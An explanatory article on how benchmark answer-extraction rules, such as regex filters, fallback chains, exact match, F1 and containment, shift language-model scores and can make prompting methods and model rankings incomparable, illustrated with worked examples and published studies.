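# How answer-extraction rules in language-model benchmarks can make prompting methods incomparable

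## From a written response to a score

A language model is a program that takes in text and writes a continuation, and a benchmark is a set of questions with known answers used to test such programs. Researchers use benchmarks to compare models, and also to compare prompting methods, such as telling a model to reason step by step or letting it search a database before it answers. The result is a score, usually the percentage of questions the model got right.

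A second program produces that percentage. The model writes text, anywhere from one word to several pages, and the program has to find the answer in it and compare it with the correct one. The program can miss a correct answer that appears in an unexpected place, or give credit to a response that never settled on an answer.

### What a benchmark consists of

A single question or problem in a benchmark is an item. Each item has a gold answer, which is the answer or list of accepted answers that the benchmark treats as correct. *Standard Scorers*, a documentation page from the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), gives a sample item that asks for the capital of France and has the gold answer "Paris". Because the same name can often be written in several ways, TriviaQA and NQ-Open, two collections of factual questions, list several accepted answers. *Profile-Then-Reason* (2026), which tests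 a method for models that use tools, counts a match with any of them as correct.

A prompting method is a way of asking a model. *The Prompt Report* (Schulhoff, Ilie and colleagues, 2024) counted 58 such methods for text alone. Some just add a sentence to the prompt. *A Looming Replication Crisis in Evaluating Behavior in Language Models?* (Vaugrante, Niepert and Hagendorff, 2024) tested five methods on the same 750 questions: adding "Let's think step by step", casting the model as an expert, adding an emotional appeal such as "This is very important to my career", describing the user as very educated or very uneducated, and stating the question twice. In other methods, the model searches a database or runs a calculator, then gets another prompt containing the result.

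An evaluation harness is software that sends benchmark items to a model and scores the responses. Examples are Inspect, which UK AISI's page documents, and lm-evaluation-harness, from the research group EleutherAI. According to lm-evaluation-harness' *Concepts & Architecture*, whoever adds a benchmark specifies how to turn each row of data into a prompt and where to find the gold answer, and can also choose how to process the raw response before scoring and which measure to apply. Because the questions alone don't determine these choices, two researchers can download the same benchmark, score it by different rules, and both report the result under the benchmark's name.

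### The scoring steps

Scoring begins with the prompt. Many prompts tell the model to mark its final answer with a delimiter, a fixed marker that shows where the answer is. The model might have to put the answer in braces, inside \boxed{} (a command from mathematical typesetting), or on a last line after "Answer:". Other prompts leave the format open. Vaugrante and colleagues told every model to write its final answer after "####", whichever of the five methods they were testing.

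Next the model writes its response, up to a length limit that the harness sets, and this limit can greatly affect the score. Verma (2026), in *Inference for Reasoning Models*, tested Qwen3-8B on the 1,319 test questions of GSM8K, a benchmark of school mathematics, and varied only this limit. At eight tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one), the model scored 0.08%, because every response broke off at the limit. At 1,024 tokens, it scored 93.18%.

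The answer extractor, a part of the harness, selects the text in the response to treat as the answer. In an example from Schulhoff and colleagues, the extractor takes "positive" from "This phrase is positive". An extractor may look for the delimiter and take the text it marks, or it may take the last number or the last line of the response. Some scoring rules skip this step and use the whole response. When the extractor finds nothing, the harness uses a default, usually a score of zero, although *ABCD* (2026), a study of multiple-choice tests, picks an option at random.

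The harness then normalises both strings, the extracted one and the gold answer, to remove differences that nobody cares about. *Rank4Gen* (2026), a paper on choosing documents for a model to read, follows a common recipe that goes back to the reading benchmark SQuAD:

1. turn all letters into lower case;
2. delete punctuation;
3. delete the English articles "a", "an" and "the";
4. reduce each run of spaces to one.

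A similar routine in NVIDIA's evaluation software accepts " Paris. ", with its stray spaces and full stop, for the gold answer "paris".

The scoring script then checks whether the response matches the gold answer. An exact match requires the two normalised strings to be identical, while a containment match requires only that the gold answer appear somewhere in the response.

Which test makes sense depends on the kind of answer, and benchmarks use four main kinds.

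- An option letter, from a multiple-choice question, is the easiest to compare, but the SQuAD recipe would delete the answer "A" as an article.
- A number can come as 1000, 1,000 or $1,000. The same recipe would turn 3.5 into 35. Inspect's numeric test strips currency signs and thousands separators but keeps the percent sign, since, as UK AISI's *inspect_ai.scorer* explains, 60% could mean either 60 or 0.6.
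- An entity, meaning a person, place or organisation, has aliases, which is why gold answers are often lists.
- A short phrase is the hardest, because there are many ways to word it and no list will hold them all.

*XL-DocBench* (2026), a benchmark of questions about very long documents, uses a different test for each type of answer. It compares option labels directly and accepts a number within 5% of the gold answer. A phrase passes if the gold phrase appears inside the extracted answer, or if the two strings are at least 80% similar letter by letter.

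For multiple-choice items some harnesses read no text at all, and instead compare the probabilities that the model assigns to the options.

Finally the harness averages the marks. Molfese, Moroni and colleagues (2025), in *Right Answer, Wrong Score*, write this out for multiple-choice questions, and with the symbols slightly condensed their formula is

Acc(f, s) = (1/N) · Σ 1[s(tᵢ) = aᵢ]

Here N is the number of items, tᵢ is the text that model f wrote for item i, s is the procedure that extracts an answer from the text, and aᵢ is the gold answer. The bracket equals 1 if the extracted answer matches the gold answer and 0 if it doesn't. Accuracy, on the left side of the formula, depends on both the model and s, but published tables of results usually have a column only for the model.

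The scoring rule consists of the extractor, the matching test and the treatment of responses in which no answer can be found. Researchers compare two prompting methods by scoring both and subtracting one score from the other. *Profile-Then-Reason* compares its own method with an older one, ReAct, in this way, and warns that with 50 questions for each, a gap below about 10 percentage points may be due to chance. Adding questions would reduce the effect of chance but would not correct a fault in the scoring rule, because the fault recurs on every new question of the same kind.

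### One question, four responses

The question "What is the capital of Australia?" has the single gold answer "Canberra". The table shows four possible responses, each scored in three ways. The first rule extracts whatever is in braces and tests it by exact match after SQuAD normalisation, giving zero if there are no braces. The second rule is a containment match, which checks whether the gold answer appears anywhere in the response. For the last column, a careful person reads the response and decides whether it gives Canberra as the answer.

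| Response | Braces and exact match | Containment match | Careful human reader |
|---|---|---|---|
| "{Canberra}" | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| "The capital is Canberra, not Sydney" | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| "It is either Sydney or Canberra" | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| "{Canberra, Australia}" | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Average | 25% | 100% | 75% |

The braces rule makes two false rejections, scoring correct answers as wrong at different steps. In the second response, the extractor finds no braces, so "Canberra" never reaches the matching test. In the fourth, it extracts "canberra australia", which does not match "canberra". Adding "Canberra, Australia" to the gold list would fix the fourth row but not the second.

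Containment fails on the third response, which passes because it contains the string, even though it doesn't choose between two cities. This is false credit, a wrong or undecided answer scored as correct. The braces rule gives that response the right mark, but because it has no braces, not because it hedges.

People agree rather well on cases like these, so the human column is not just a matter of taste, though a generous reader might give the third response half a mark. Molfese and colleagues had four annotators pick out the intended answer from 1,000 model responses and label a response "[No valid answer]" if it contradicted itself or was otherwise invalid. On the 200 responses that all four read, their average pairwise agreement was 98.5, on a scale that corrects for chance agreement and on which 100 is perfect. Those questions were multiple-choice, with only a handful of possible answers,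 so agreement on open questions could be lower.

*Learning how to Forget* (2026), a paper on models that process long texts, describes a third rule, which passes a response if it starts with the gold answer. It passes "Concepción, Chile" when the gold answer is "Concepción", but fails "The answer is Novak Djokovic" when the gold answer is "Novak Djokovic", because the response doesn't start with the name. Once normalisation has deleted the braces, this rule would pass the first and fourth of the four Canberra responses, for a score of 50%.

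The four invented responses show that rules can disagree, but not by how much they disagree on real responses. Verma measured this in a second experiment, which had Qwen3-8B answer the GSM8K questions once and scored the same responses with three extractors. Taking the last number in each response gave a score of 90.37%, and taking the number after "####" gave 87.87%. An extractor that looked first for phrases such as "answer is", or for an equals sign, gave 54.59%, because it often picked up a number from the middle of the calculation.

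The full spread of almost 36 points probably overstates the usual problem, because the third extractor is bad and checking a few dozen responses would likely have revealed that. The 2.5-point gap between the other two is more worrying, because both are reasonable and were applied to identical text from one model. Gains from prompting methods are often no bigger than that. According to Vaugrante and colleagues, the inventors of the method of stating the question twice reported an average gain of 2.7% with two GPT models.

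*Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, recommends always using the same scoring criteria, so that evaluators compare the responses and not the way of judging them. Comparison is hardly possible without a shared rule, but a shared rule doesn't guarantee that differences in scores reflect differences in answers. For example, one prompting method might lead a model to write "{Canberra}" and another might lead it to write "The capital is Canberra, not Sydney". The braces rule gives the first method full marks and the second none, although the answers are the same. Under containment the two methods tie, but so does a third whose responses all read "It is either Sydney or Canberra".

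## Scoring rules that require a fixed answer format

The braces rule in the Canberra example checks only one marked place in a response. Many rules for mathematics and multiple-choice benchmarks work this way. They take very little compute to run, and they seldom give credit to a response that gives two possible answers. But models vary widely in how often they put the answer in the required place.

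### How the extractor finds the answer

MMLU-Pro is a benchmark of about 14,000 academic questions with ten options each. Its usual prompt, which *ABCD* reproduces, tells the model to think step by step and finish with "the answer is $X", where X is the letter of an option. Other prompts show the format only through a few solved questions that all end the same way, and rely on the model to copy the ending.

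The harness then searches the response with a regular expression, which is a pattern that describes a set of strings. The MMLU-Pro code starts with this one:

`answer is \(?([A-J])\)?`

The pattern matches the words "answer is", a space, an optional opening bracket, a capital letter from A to J, and an optional closing bracket. The harness keeps only the letter, so it extracts C from both "the answer is C" and "the answer is (C)". It finds nothing in "the answer is: C" or "the answer is option C", because the pattern allows only a space and an optional bracket between "is" and the letter. Any text can follow the letter, so "The answer is Helium" gives H. The extractor in *Same Answer, New Box* (2026), a study of how extraction affects the measured gains from training, avoids that error by rejecting a letter directly followed by another letter.

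If the pattern matches in several places, the code has to use one of the matches. The evaluation code for MATH, a set of competition problems, takes the last \boxed{} in the response, while OpenAI's simple-evals takes the first "Answer:". Either rule can extract the wrong answer. If a model writes "Answer: B", checks its work and ends with "Answer: C", the first match is B even though the model's final answer is C. The last match is wrong when a model answers the question, then makes up another one and answers that too, as models without chat training often do.

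Many extractors also have fallbacks, looser patterns that the harness tries in order when the first finds nothing. *INCLUDE-2.0* (2026), a multilingual multiple-choice benchmark, asks for the letter inside a pair of answer tags. Its extractor accepts, in this order:

1. a letter alone inside the tags;
2. the first letter from A to D inside the tags, so that "A." passes;
3. a bare letter without tags;
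4. a letter at the start of the response, followed by punctuation and text;
5. an explicit phrase such as "answer is A".

A response scores zero if none of the five steps can extract an answer from it. The benchmark's developers used only step 1 at first, and added the others after looking at how the models wrote their answers.

Fallbacks are often added this way, after someone notices a model failing, and they can be applied inconsistently. The *LFM2 Technical Report* (2025), on a family of small models, compares them with others on GSM8K. It extracts answers by looking for "####", then "ANSWER:", then "answer is", and finally the last number in the text. Alongside a strict score, it reports a looser one that accepts a substring match, because Google's Gemma 3 models did badly under the strict test. On GSM-Plus, a benchmark derived from GSM8K, the report uses the same prompt and extraction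 chain but only the strict test.

### Two filters for GSM8K

In lm-evaluation-harness, extraction rules are called filters, and GSM8K has two. *Same Answer, New Box* copied both from the current code. The strict-match filter takes the first number after "####", and flexible-extract takes the last number anywhere in the response. When strict-match finds nothing, it returns "[invalid]", which can't match any gold answer. Flexible-extract also returns "[invalid]" for nearly all responses without a digit, but for about 1% of them it returns a string of punctuation, because its number pattern allows periods and commas.

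The following table applies the two filters to five invented responses. The question is how many dollars three friends spend if each buys a $5 sandwich and a $3 drink, and the gold answer is 24.

| Fault | Response | strict-match | flexible-extract |
|---|---|---|---|
| No delimiter | "Together they spend 24 dollars." | nothing | 24 |
| Another delimiter | "The total is \boxed{24}" | nothing | 24 |
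| Extra text after the delimiter | "#### $24" | nothing | 24 |
| Cut off before the answer | "Each friend spends 5 + 3 = 8" | nothing | 8 |
| Stray number after the answer | "#### 24. Confidence: 95%" | 24 | 95 |

A model can lose most of its score when its answers lack the required delimiters. *zip2zip++* (2026), a paper on compressing the text a model processes, tested Phi-3.5-mini, a small model from Microsoft. Without compression, the model scored 37% under the strict filter and 75% under the flexible one. With an older compression method, it scored 4% and 36%. That method therefore reduced the model's score by about 90% under the strict filter, but by about half under the flexible one.

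Sometimes a model marks its answer, but not in the form that the rule requires. In *Enhanced LLM Reasoning by Optimizing Reward Functions with Search-Driven Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the extractor required a number inside solution tags. One of the trained models scored 58.5% when the others scored about 65%, apparently because it often wrote the tags slightly differently. With a fallback that accepted a number elsewhere in the response, it scored 67.7%, level with the others. An extractor can also miss a correct answer because of a single missing character. *Same Answer, New Box* examined 43 correct answers that its own extractor had missed from one model, and 27 of them contained "boxed{B}" without the backslash.

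A response that breaks off before giving an answer should be marked wrong. Flexible-extract does this in the fourth row only by luck, because it would have marked the same fragment correct if the gold answer had been 8. When many responses are cut off, there may also be few answers left to compare. In *Same Answer, New Box*, a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, reached the length limit on almost every question, and the study's extractor found an answer in only 3.6% of its MMLU-Pro responses.

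An extractor can also truncate the response itself. XTuner, a toolkit for training language models, has strict and flexible GSM8K rules similar to those above, but it searches only the last 300 characters of a long response to save time. A comment in the code describes this as "a safe approximation for 300 tokens". English text averages about four characters per token, so 300 characters is closer to 75 tokens. An answer followed by a paragraph of explanation falls outside that window.

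On real responses, the better filter depends on the models, even though flexible-extract read three of the table's five examples correctly and the other filter read only one. *vSkipper* (Da, Ferhatosmanoglu and Kalyvianaki, 2026) compared Llama-3-8B with FlexiDepth, a version of the same model that skips some layers to save computation, on the full GSM8K test set.

| | Llama-3-8B | FlexiDepth |
|---|---|---|
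| strict-match finds no usable number | 271 (20.5%) | 121 (9.2%) |
| flexible-extract reads the wrong number | 0 | 38 (2.9%) |

FlexiDepth scored 5.31 points higher than the full Llama-3-8B model under strict-match but 5.53 points lower under flexible-extract. Llama-3-8B often left out the "####" marker or put a dollar sign before the digits, as in "#### $21", which strict-match can't parse. FlexiDepth sometimes added a line such as "Confidence: 95%" after its answer, and flexible-extract took 95 as the answer.

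Da and colleagues settled on a combined rule, which uses flexible-extract only when strict-match finds no number. Under that rule, FlexiDepth is 3.26 points behind. This is probably the best of the three estimates, since the two faults occur in different responses and the combined rule handles both correctly. In their later tests of the served systems, strict-match misread a response that flexible-extract would have read correctly in at most 0.61% of cases.

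*zip2zip++* adopted nearly the same rule because of one model, a baseline with 14 billion parameters. The last-number filter failed on 275 of that model's 1,319 responses, and the combined rule raised its score from 49% to 70%. No other score in the comparison changed by more than half a point, so testing the last-number filter on any of the other models would not have revealed the problem.

A filter that fails less often can still change a conclusion. *Where KV-Cache Error Lives in Looped Language Models* (2026) compares methods of compressing a model's working memory. It uses a version of GSM8K in which the strict filter requires the words "The answer is". That filter failed on 227 responses with one method and 256 with another, and the first method scored higher. Under the flexible filter, the first method had 816 correct answers and the second had 818. The paper keeps the strict scores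 as its main result but describes the first method's advantage as sensitive to extraction.

*Certifying Compressed Language Models* (2026) compared the effect of changing the harness settings with the effect of changing the model. During preparation for the study, correcting a configuration fault in lm-evaluation-harness raised a GSM8K score from 23.2% to 56.6% without changing the model's output. The study then tested a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, on 200 GSM8K questions and counted how many marks changed from right to wrong or from wrong to right under different harness settings. Switching the filter changed marks about 1.6 times as often as replacing the model with a compressed version did. The ratio is rough because the sample was small, but most papers on compression look for effects much smaller than this.

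### The MMLU-Pro chain and its random guess

For multiple-choice questions, the last fallback is usually a search for any letter that could be an option. The MMLU-Pro chain has four steps, which *ABCD* sets out from the benchmark's code:

1. the letter after "answer is";
2. the letter after "Answer:" or "answer:";
3. the last capital letter from A to J that stands alone as a word;
4. an option chosen at random.

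The third step can pick up letters that have nothing to do with the options. With ten options, the pronoun "I" counts as a valid answer, as does the "A" at the start of a sentence. A response that ends "the patient is short of vitamin C" is scored as choosing option C. According to *Same Answer, New Box*, the corresponding rule in the evaluation code for the Qwen2.5-Math models ignores case, so every "a" in the text can count as option A.

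This matters more when more responses reach step 3. *ABCD* counted how many responses from 13 models reached the later steps of an adapted chain, which reads an option's full text instead of its letter. The first pattern caught more than 95% of responses for most models, but only 73% and 84% for two DeepSeek models, mainly because those models left out spaces. The adapted chain tries the last sentence of a response before guessing at random, and 17% and 10% of the DeepSeek responses reached that step. Only one response in the experiment needed a random guess. The original chain has no last-sentence step, so it would have to use a stray letter or a guess for responses like these.

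The later steps in an extraction chain are also less reliable when they do find an answer. *Same Answer, New Box* compared its six-step extractor with two language models that read the same 2,720 multiple-choice responses, with a third settling disagreements. When the extractor found a letter in \boxed{}, its answer matched theirs more than 99% of the time. When it found one after "Answer:", the match was 98.6% for responses from base models but only 84% for those from models with further training. The extractor relied on a line containing only a letter in three responses, and it was wrong in all three.

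That extractor deliberately returned nothing when the answer was unclear. In a pilot, the same study had tried one that fell back on any word after "answer is" or an equals sign. It extracted an answer where none existed in 10.0% of one model's outputs and 4.2% of another's, a difference that could change their ranking. When Vaugrante and colleagues tried verification methods from earlier studies of prompting, they similarly found that functions relying only on regular expressions were generally too vague and misclassified responses.

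### When the extractor finds nothing

A response often contains an answer even when the extractor finds none. The cautious extractor in *Same Answer, New Box* found no answer in 388 of the 2,720 responses. Language models that read those 388 found an answer in about 71% of them and the correct answer in about 46%. The choice of how to score such responses can change a result by more than most prompting methods do.

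Suppose a benchmark has 1,000 questions with ten options each, of which 700 are easy and 300 hard. Direct questioning always produces a readable answer, and it gets 630 easy questions and 120 hard ones right, for a score of 75%. Step-by-step reasoning is just as accurate when it finishes, but it runs into the length limit on 200 of the hard questions. It gets 630 of the 700 easy questions right, and 40 of the 100 hard ones it finishes. Its score depends on how the harness treats the 200 unfinished answers.

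| Treatment of the 200 unread responses | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as wrong | 670 / 1,000 | 67.0% |
| Pick an option at random | (670 + 20) / 1,000 | 69.0% on average |
| Drop them | 670 / 800 | 83.8% |
| Ask again with a higher limit (150 finish, 60 correctly) | (670 + 60) / 1,000 | 73.0% |

If the harness drops the unread responses, the second method beats the first by almost 9 points, even though it answered 80 fewer questions correctly. Dropping responses is harmless only if their questions are as easy as the rest. Here they are harder, since the method gets 84% of the questions with readable responses right but would get about 40% of the others. Long reasoning is most likely to hit a length limit on hard questions, so the same bias should be common in practice. Readers can spot it if the paper reports how many responses it dropped.

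Counting unread responses as wrong never inflates a score, but it gives a correct answer in the wrong place the same mark as an incorrect answer. Whether that is appropriate depends on the purpose of the test. Replacing unread responses with random guesses adds, on average, one mark for every ten unread responses when there are ten options, and one for every four when there are four. A method therefore gains a little from unreadable responses, and its score changes slightly from run to run unless the harness fixes the random seed.

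Asking the model again recovers real answers, but it gives the model a second attempt at only some questions. If the second prompt is worded differently, it also changes the prompting method under test. In the table, asking again brings the second method close to the first, but a gap remains because 50 responses are still unfinished.

When the "####" marker was missing, Vaugrante and colleagues kept the whole response and put it through their remaining checks, which included string rules, a reading by GPT-4o and manual double-checks. This saves many correct answers, but responses with and without the marker then go through different tests.

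Extraction software can determine how an unparseable response is scored without anyone noticing. The nine extractors in *Same Answer, New Box* handle such responses in five different ways. Some return nothing, some return "[invalid]" or an empty string, and one returns the entire response. Under exact-match scoring, the result is nearly always a zero. But if the scorer only checks whether the output contains the correct answer, returning the entire response turns a strict rule into a very generous one.

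### The Open LLM Leaderboard in 2025

The largest known correction of a scoring rule that required a fixed answer format was on the Open LLM Leaderboard, which is no longer active. It ranked models that anyone could submit to Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models. Its MATH-Hard test used the 1,324 hardest problems from the MATH benchmark. The prompt contained five solved examples, and the model had to end its answer as they did, with "Final answer is [ANSWER]. I hope it is correct." That wording came from the paper on Minerva, an earlier model for mathematics.

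To score an answer, the evaluator extracted the text between the two fixed phrases, converted it into a mathematical expression with the program SymPy, and compared the expression with the gold answer. Hugging Face's *Fixing Open LLM Leaderboard with Math-Verify* (2025) gives examples of failures at each step, alongside the results from the replacement parser, Math-Verify.

| Step | Text | Old evaluator | Math-Verify |
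|---|---|---|---|
| Extraction | "So it's \frac{1}{9}" | nothing | 1/9 |
| Extraction | "Concluding he has \boxed{5} cars" | nothing | 5 |
| Conversion | 2x + 4y + z − 19 = 0 | 0 | the whole equation |
| Conversion | 100% | nothing | 1 |
| Comparison | 1/3 and 0.333333 | different | equal |
| Comparison | k = 1 and 1 | different | equal |

The response that gave the plane equation in the third row used the required sentence almost word for word, but the evaluator still kept only the zero on the right-hand side. Better compliance with the format would have fixed only the first two rows.

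In February 2025, Hugging Face re-scored all 3,751 models ever submitted. Scores rose by an average of 61 problems, or 4.66 points. The gains were largest in algebra (8.27 points) and prealgebra (6.93 points), probably because answers there are often sets or matrices, which the old evaluator handled badly. A few models rose by nearly 90 points in these two subjects.

The gains varied widely between models, so they could change the ranking. Hugging Face had first noticed the problem when Alibaba's Qwen models scored well below the results Alibaba reported. Under Math-Verify, the Qwen models' scores more than doubled. The scores of DeepSeek models almost tripled, because these models usually put the answer in \boxed{}, which the old evaluator couldn't extract. The old evaluator had therefore missed more than half of the correct answers from Qwen models and nearly two thirds of those from DeepSeek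 models.

Nvidia's AceMath models moved to the top of MATH-Hard, and models derived from Qwen took nearly all the places just below them. In the overall ranking, which combined MATH-Hard with several other tests, the first four places stayed the same, but many models further down climbed 200 places or more.

Hugging Face, which built Math-Verify, doesn't report in its post how often the new parser credits a wrong answer, so some of the added marks may be undeserved. For example, accepting 0.333333 for 1/3 is sensible in most problems but not in one that asks for an exact value. But such leniency can't explain why scores nearly tripled for models that used \boxed{}, and the post's examples show that the old evaluator rejected correct answers. Before the re-scoring, someone using this leaderboard to choose an open model for mathematics would have passed over some of the best ones because of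 how they formatted their final answers.

### Frontier models in the 2026 IOL-AI Challenge

Stronger models may still have this problem. In the International Linguistics Olympiad, school students work out the rules of languages they have never seen. *The IOL-AI Challenge* (Sánchez, Berrada and colleagues, 2026) tested a range of models, including some of the strongest available that summer, on the problems from the 2026 individual contest. The problems contain 14 tasks, most of which require a list of answers.

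The prompt asked for either a JSON list or one answer per line without numbering. The scorer compared the model's list with the list of correct answers position by position. If a model left out the second of six answers, the last four moved up one place, and the scorer marked them wrong even if they were correct. The score was the geometric mean of two percentages, one for exact matches and one for overlapping sequences of letters.

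The organisers scored the outputs both as written and after light parsing, which removed things like formatting marks and item labels and repaired lists that a model had written on a single line.

| Model | Before parsing | After parsing | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 61.0 | 75.1 | +14.1 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 52.2 | 52.2 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 49.6 | 56.4 | +6.8 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 45.2 | 45.2 | 0 |
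| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 36.9 | 41.0 | +4.1 |
| Qwen 3.7 Max | 35.9 | 39.2 | +3.3 |
| GLM-5.2 | 30.5 | 45.0 | +14.5 |

GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.6 Flash change places, and GLM-5.2 overtakes both DeepSeek V4 Pro and Qwen 3.7 Max. The organisers sent the two frontier models with the highest parsed scores to the olympiad's jury for grading by hand. Under the unparsed scores, GPT-5.6 Sol would have gone instead of Gemini 3.6 Flash.

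The jury gave 79.5 points out of 100 to Claude Opus 4.8, enough for a gold medal, and 60.5 to Gemini 3.6 Flash. Both marks are much closer to the parsed scores than to the unparsed ones. The comparison is loose because the jury also marked the models' explanations, but it suggests that parsing mostly recovered real answers.

A format-compliance rate doesn't show how many points a model loses to format errors, because the loss depends on how many correct answers those errors hide. Before parsing, Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.6 Flash each produced the expected line format on 13 of 14 tasks (92.9%). Parsing then raised Claude's score by 14.1 points and Gemini's by 6.8, but didn't change GPT's.

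With only 14 tasks, one badly formatted list can change a score substantially, so the exact gains would probably differ on another year's problems. Sánchez and colleagues tuned their extraction script on an older set of linguistic puzzles, but they describe the rules for the frontier models as post hoc, and rules written after seeing the outputs tend to suit those outputs. Parsing slightly lowered one score in their table, Gemma 4 31B's, from 23.3 to 23.2, although they report that it never lowered any.

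The challenge also had an open competition, in which 46 teams entered systems that had to run on one modest graphics processor within 30 minutes. Thirty-three teams tried step-by-step reasoning. Among the 25 that submitted runs with and without it, the runs with reasoning scored 1.55 points lower on average, and none of the ten best entries used it. Sánchez and colleagues say that the reasoning text made answers harder to extract and used up the limited running time. The results don't separate these two effects, so they can't show whether reasoning made the answers worse. The leading teams asked for answers only and put their effort into parsers and decoding settings. The winner scored 19.79, compared with 9.40 for the organisers' baseline, which used the same underlying model.

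## Scoring rules that search free text for the correct answer

Many benchmarks ask for a name, a date or a short phrase and let the model answer in its own words. Because no delimiter marks the answer, the scorer compares the whole response with the gold answers. Some scoring rules can find the answer anywhere in the response, but the score depends on how the model words the answer and how much else it writes.

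### Five tests and their formulas

In the formulas below, r is the response, G is the set of gold answers and g is any one of them, all after normalisation. The lengths |r| and |g| are in words, and |G| is the number of gold answers.

- Exact match gives 1 if r = g for some g in G, and 0 otherwise.
- Token-level F1 gives partial credit for shared words. If r and g share c words, precision is P = c/|r|, recall is R = c/|g|, and F1 = 2PR/(P + R). With several gold answers, the highest F1 counts.
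- One-way containment gives 1 if some g appears in r, and 0 otherwise.
- Two-way containment gives 1 if some g appears in r, or r appears in some g, and 0 otherwise.
- The fraction of gold answers found is the number of members of G that appear in r, divided by |G|.

In an example from *AB-RAG* (Kamthan, 2026), a study of models that look up passages before answering, the gold answer is "Wichita" and the model wrote "Wichita, Kansas". The two strings share one word, so precision is 1/2, recall is 1/1 and F1 = (2 × 0.5 × 1)/(0.5 + 1) = 0.67. Exact match gives 0, and both containment tests give 1.

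The F1 formula simplifies to 2c/(|r| + |g|), so every extra word lowers the score. *Evaluating Open-Domain Question Answering in the Era of Large Language Models* (Kamalloo, Dziri and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of the response "Michael Jordan returned to the NBA in 1995", where the gold answer is "1995". Without its article the response has seven words, so this correct answer scores 2/(7 + 1) = 0.25. F1 can also give wrong answers substantial credit. If the gold answer is "8 September 2010", the wrong date "9 September 2010" scores 0.67, the same as "Wichita, Kansas".

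The fraction version is meant for questions with several correct answers, and it works only if each member of G is a separate answer. *Groundedness in Retrieval-augmented Long-form Generation* (Stolfo, 2024) gives an example in which the gold answers are "Pacific Ocean", "Gulf of California" and "Sea of Cortez", and a response that includes the first two scores 2/3. But the Sea of Cortez is another name for the Gulf of California, so the response loses a third of the mark for leaving out a synonym.

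Stolfo calls this measure "exact match", although it tests for substrings. Some papers on knowledge graphs report the result of a containment test as Hits@1. Readers therefore need the formula or the code to know which test produced a score.

### How correct answers fail and wrong ones pass

The following table lists the usual errors, with one example of each. Exact match gives all ten responses a 0, which is the right score only for the last five.

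| Problem | Gold answer | Response | Correct? | F1 | One-way | Two-way |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alias | Bhimrao Ramji Ambedkar | "B. R. Ambedkar" | yes | 0.33 | 0 | 0 |
| Date order | 8 September 2010 | "September 8, 2010" | yes | 1.00 | 0 | 0 |
| Units | 180 cm | "1.8 metres" | yes | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Partial name | Lionel Messi | "Messi" | yes | 0.67 | 0 | 1 |
| Number word | 6 | "six" | yes | 0 | 0 | 0 |
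| List | Jupiter | "Jupiter, Saturn, Neptune" | no | 0.50 | 1 | 1 |
| Hedge | 1912 | "1911 or 1912" | no | 0.50 | 1 | 1 |
| "X, not Y" | Edward Hopper | "Norman Rockwell, not Edward Hopper" | no | 0.57 | 1 | 1 |
| Gold answer inside a longer word | Oman | "Romania" | no | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Response is part of the gold answer | South Sudan | "Sudan" | no | 0.67 | 0 | 1 |

No F1 threshold would separate the correct responses from the wrong ones, because "Sudan", which is wrong, scores as high as "Messi" and higher than "B. R. Ambedkar", which are both correct. Two-way containment accepts "Messi", but it also accepts any other fragment of a gold answer, including "Sudan", which is a different country.

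Some of these errors are easy to fix. A longer list of gold answers handles aliases, and a date parser handles date order. Matching whole words instead of substrings stops "Oman" from matching "Romania" and "6" from matching "1996". But whole-word matching can miss a correct answer that runs into other text. *Not One Belief* (Tran, 2026) reports this problem with Llama-3-8B, which failed to stop after its answer and went straight into the header of another turn, so the last word of the answer was joined to the header. Cutting the text at the header changed between 9% and 19% of the marks on the model's second answers.

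Lists, hedges and rejected alternatives are harder to score correctly because they contain the gold answer as a whole word. A rule would have to use the rest of the sentence to determine whether the model commits to that answer, offers it as one of several, or rejects it. Tran screened most models' answers with a regular expression for negation, but that can't catch a hedge such as "1911 or 1912".

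### Longer responses and lists of guesses

Suppose a model has narrowed a question down to n equally likely candidates, exactly one of which is correct. If the response names k of them, one-way containment gives credit with probability k/n, the chance that the correct candidate is among those named. Exact match gives credit with probability 1/n if the response names one candidate, and never if it names more.

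F1 falls between the two. If every candidate is a single word and the response contains nothing else, a list of k names that includes the gold answer scores 2/(k + 1). The expected F1 is therefore 2k/(n(k + 1)). With four candidates, the expected scores are:

| Candidates named | One-way containment | Exact match | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| 2 | 50% | 0% | 33% |
| 3 | 75% | 0% | 37.5% |
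| 4 | 100% | 0% | 40% |

The model has the same information in every row. If the candidates aren't equally likely, the probability of credit under containment is the sum of the named candidates' probabilities, so naming another candidate never lowers the expected score.

Small differences in answer style can change scores. Suppose that on 10% of the questions, a model assigns equal probability to two answers, one of which is correct. One prompting method leads it to name both, and another leads it to pick one. On average, the first method will score 5 points higher under containment and 5 points lower under exact match, although the model's knowledge is the same with either method.

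Models sometimes list several answers to a question, even when told to be brief. In *Verbosity ≠ Veracity*, Zhang, Das and Zhang (2024) asked 14 models to answer as concisely as possible, with a single phrase if they could, and used only questions whose gold answers had at most three words. On questions about books and film scripts, 50.4% of GPT-4o's responses were still longer than three words. The researchers then sorted verbose responses that were not fully correct into five types, one of which is enumerating, or giving several answers so that one might be right. For Gemini 1.5 Flash on questions about research papers, enumerating made up 47.6% of these responses.

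Verbose responses still did worse on average. On the research-paper questions, they contained about 42% of the words in the gold answers, compared with 63% for concise responses, even though a longer text has more chances to include any given word. This doesn't contradict the calculation above, because the models were less certain when they wrote more, and so they probably gave lists mostly on questions they would have got wrong with a single guess.

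Containment correctly rejects the model's answer in one of the study's examples, but only by luck. The question asks what costumes some teenagers have to wear, the gold answer is "Bunny costumes", and the model replied "Pig, donkey, rabbit". This list fails because it doesn't contain the full phrase "Bunny costumes". Containment would have accepted "Pig costumes, donkey costumes, bunny costumes", which is just as much a guess.

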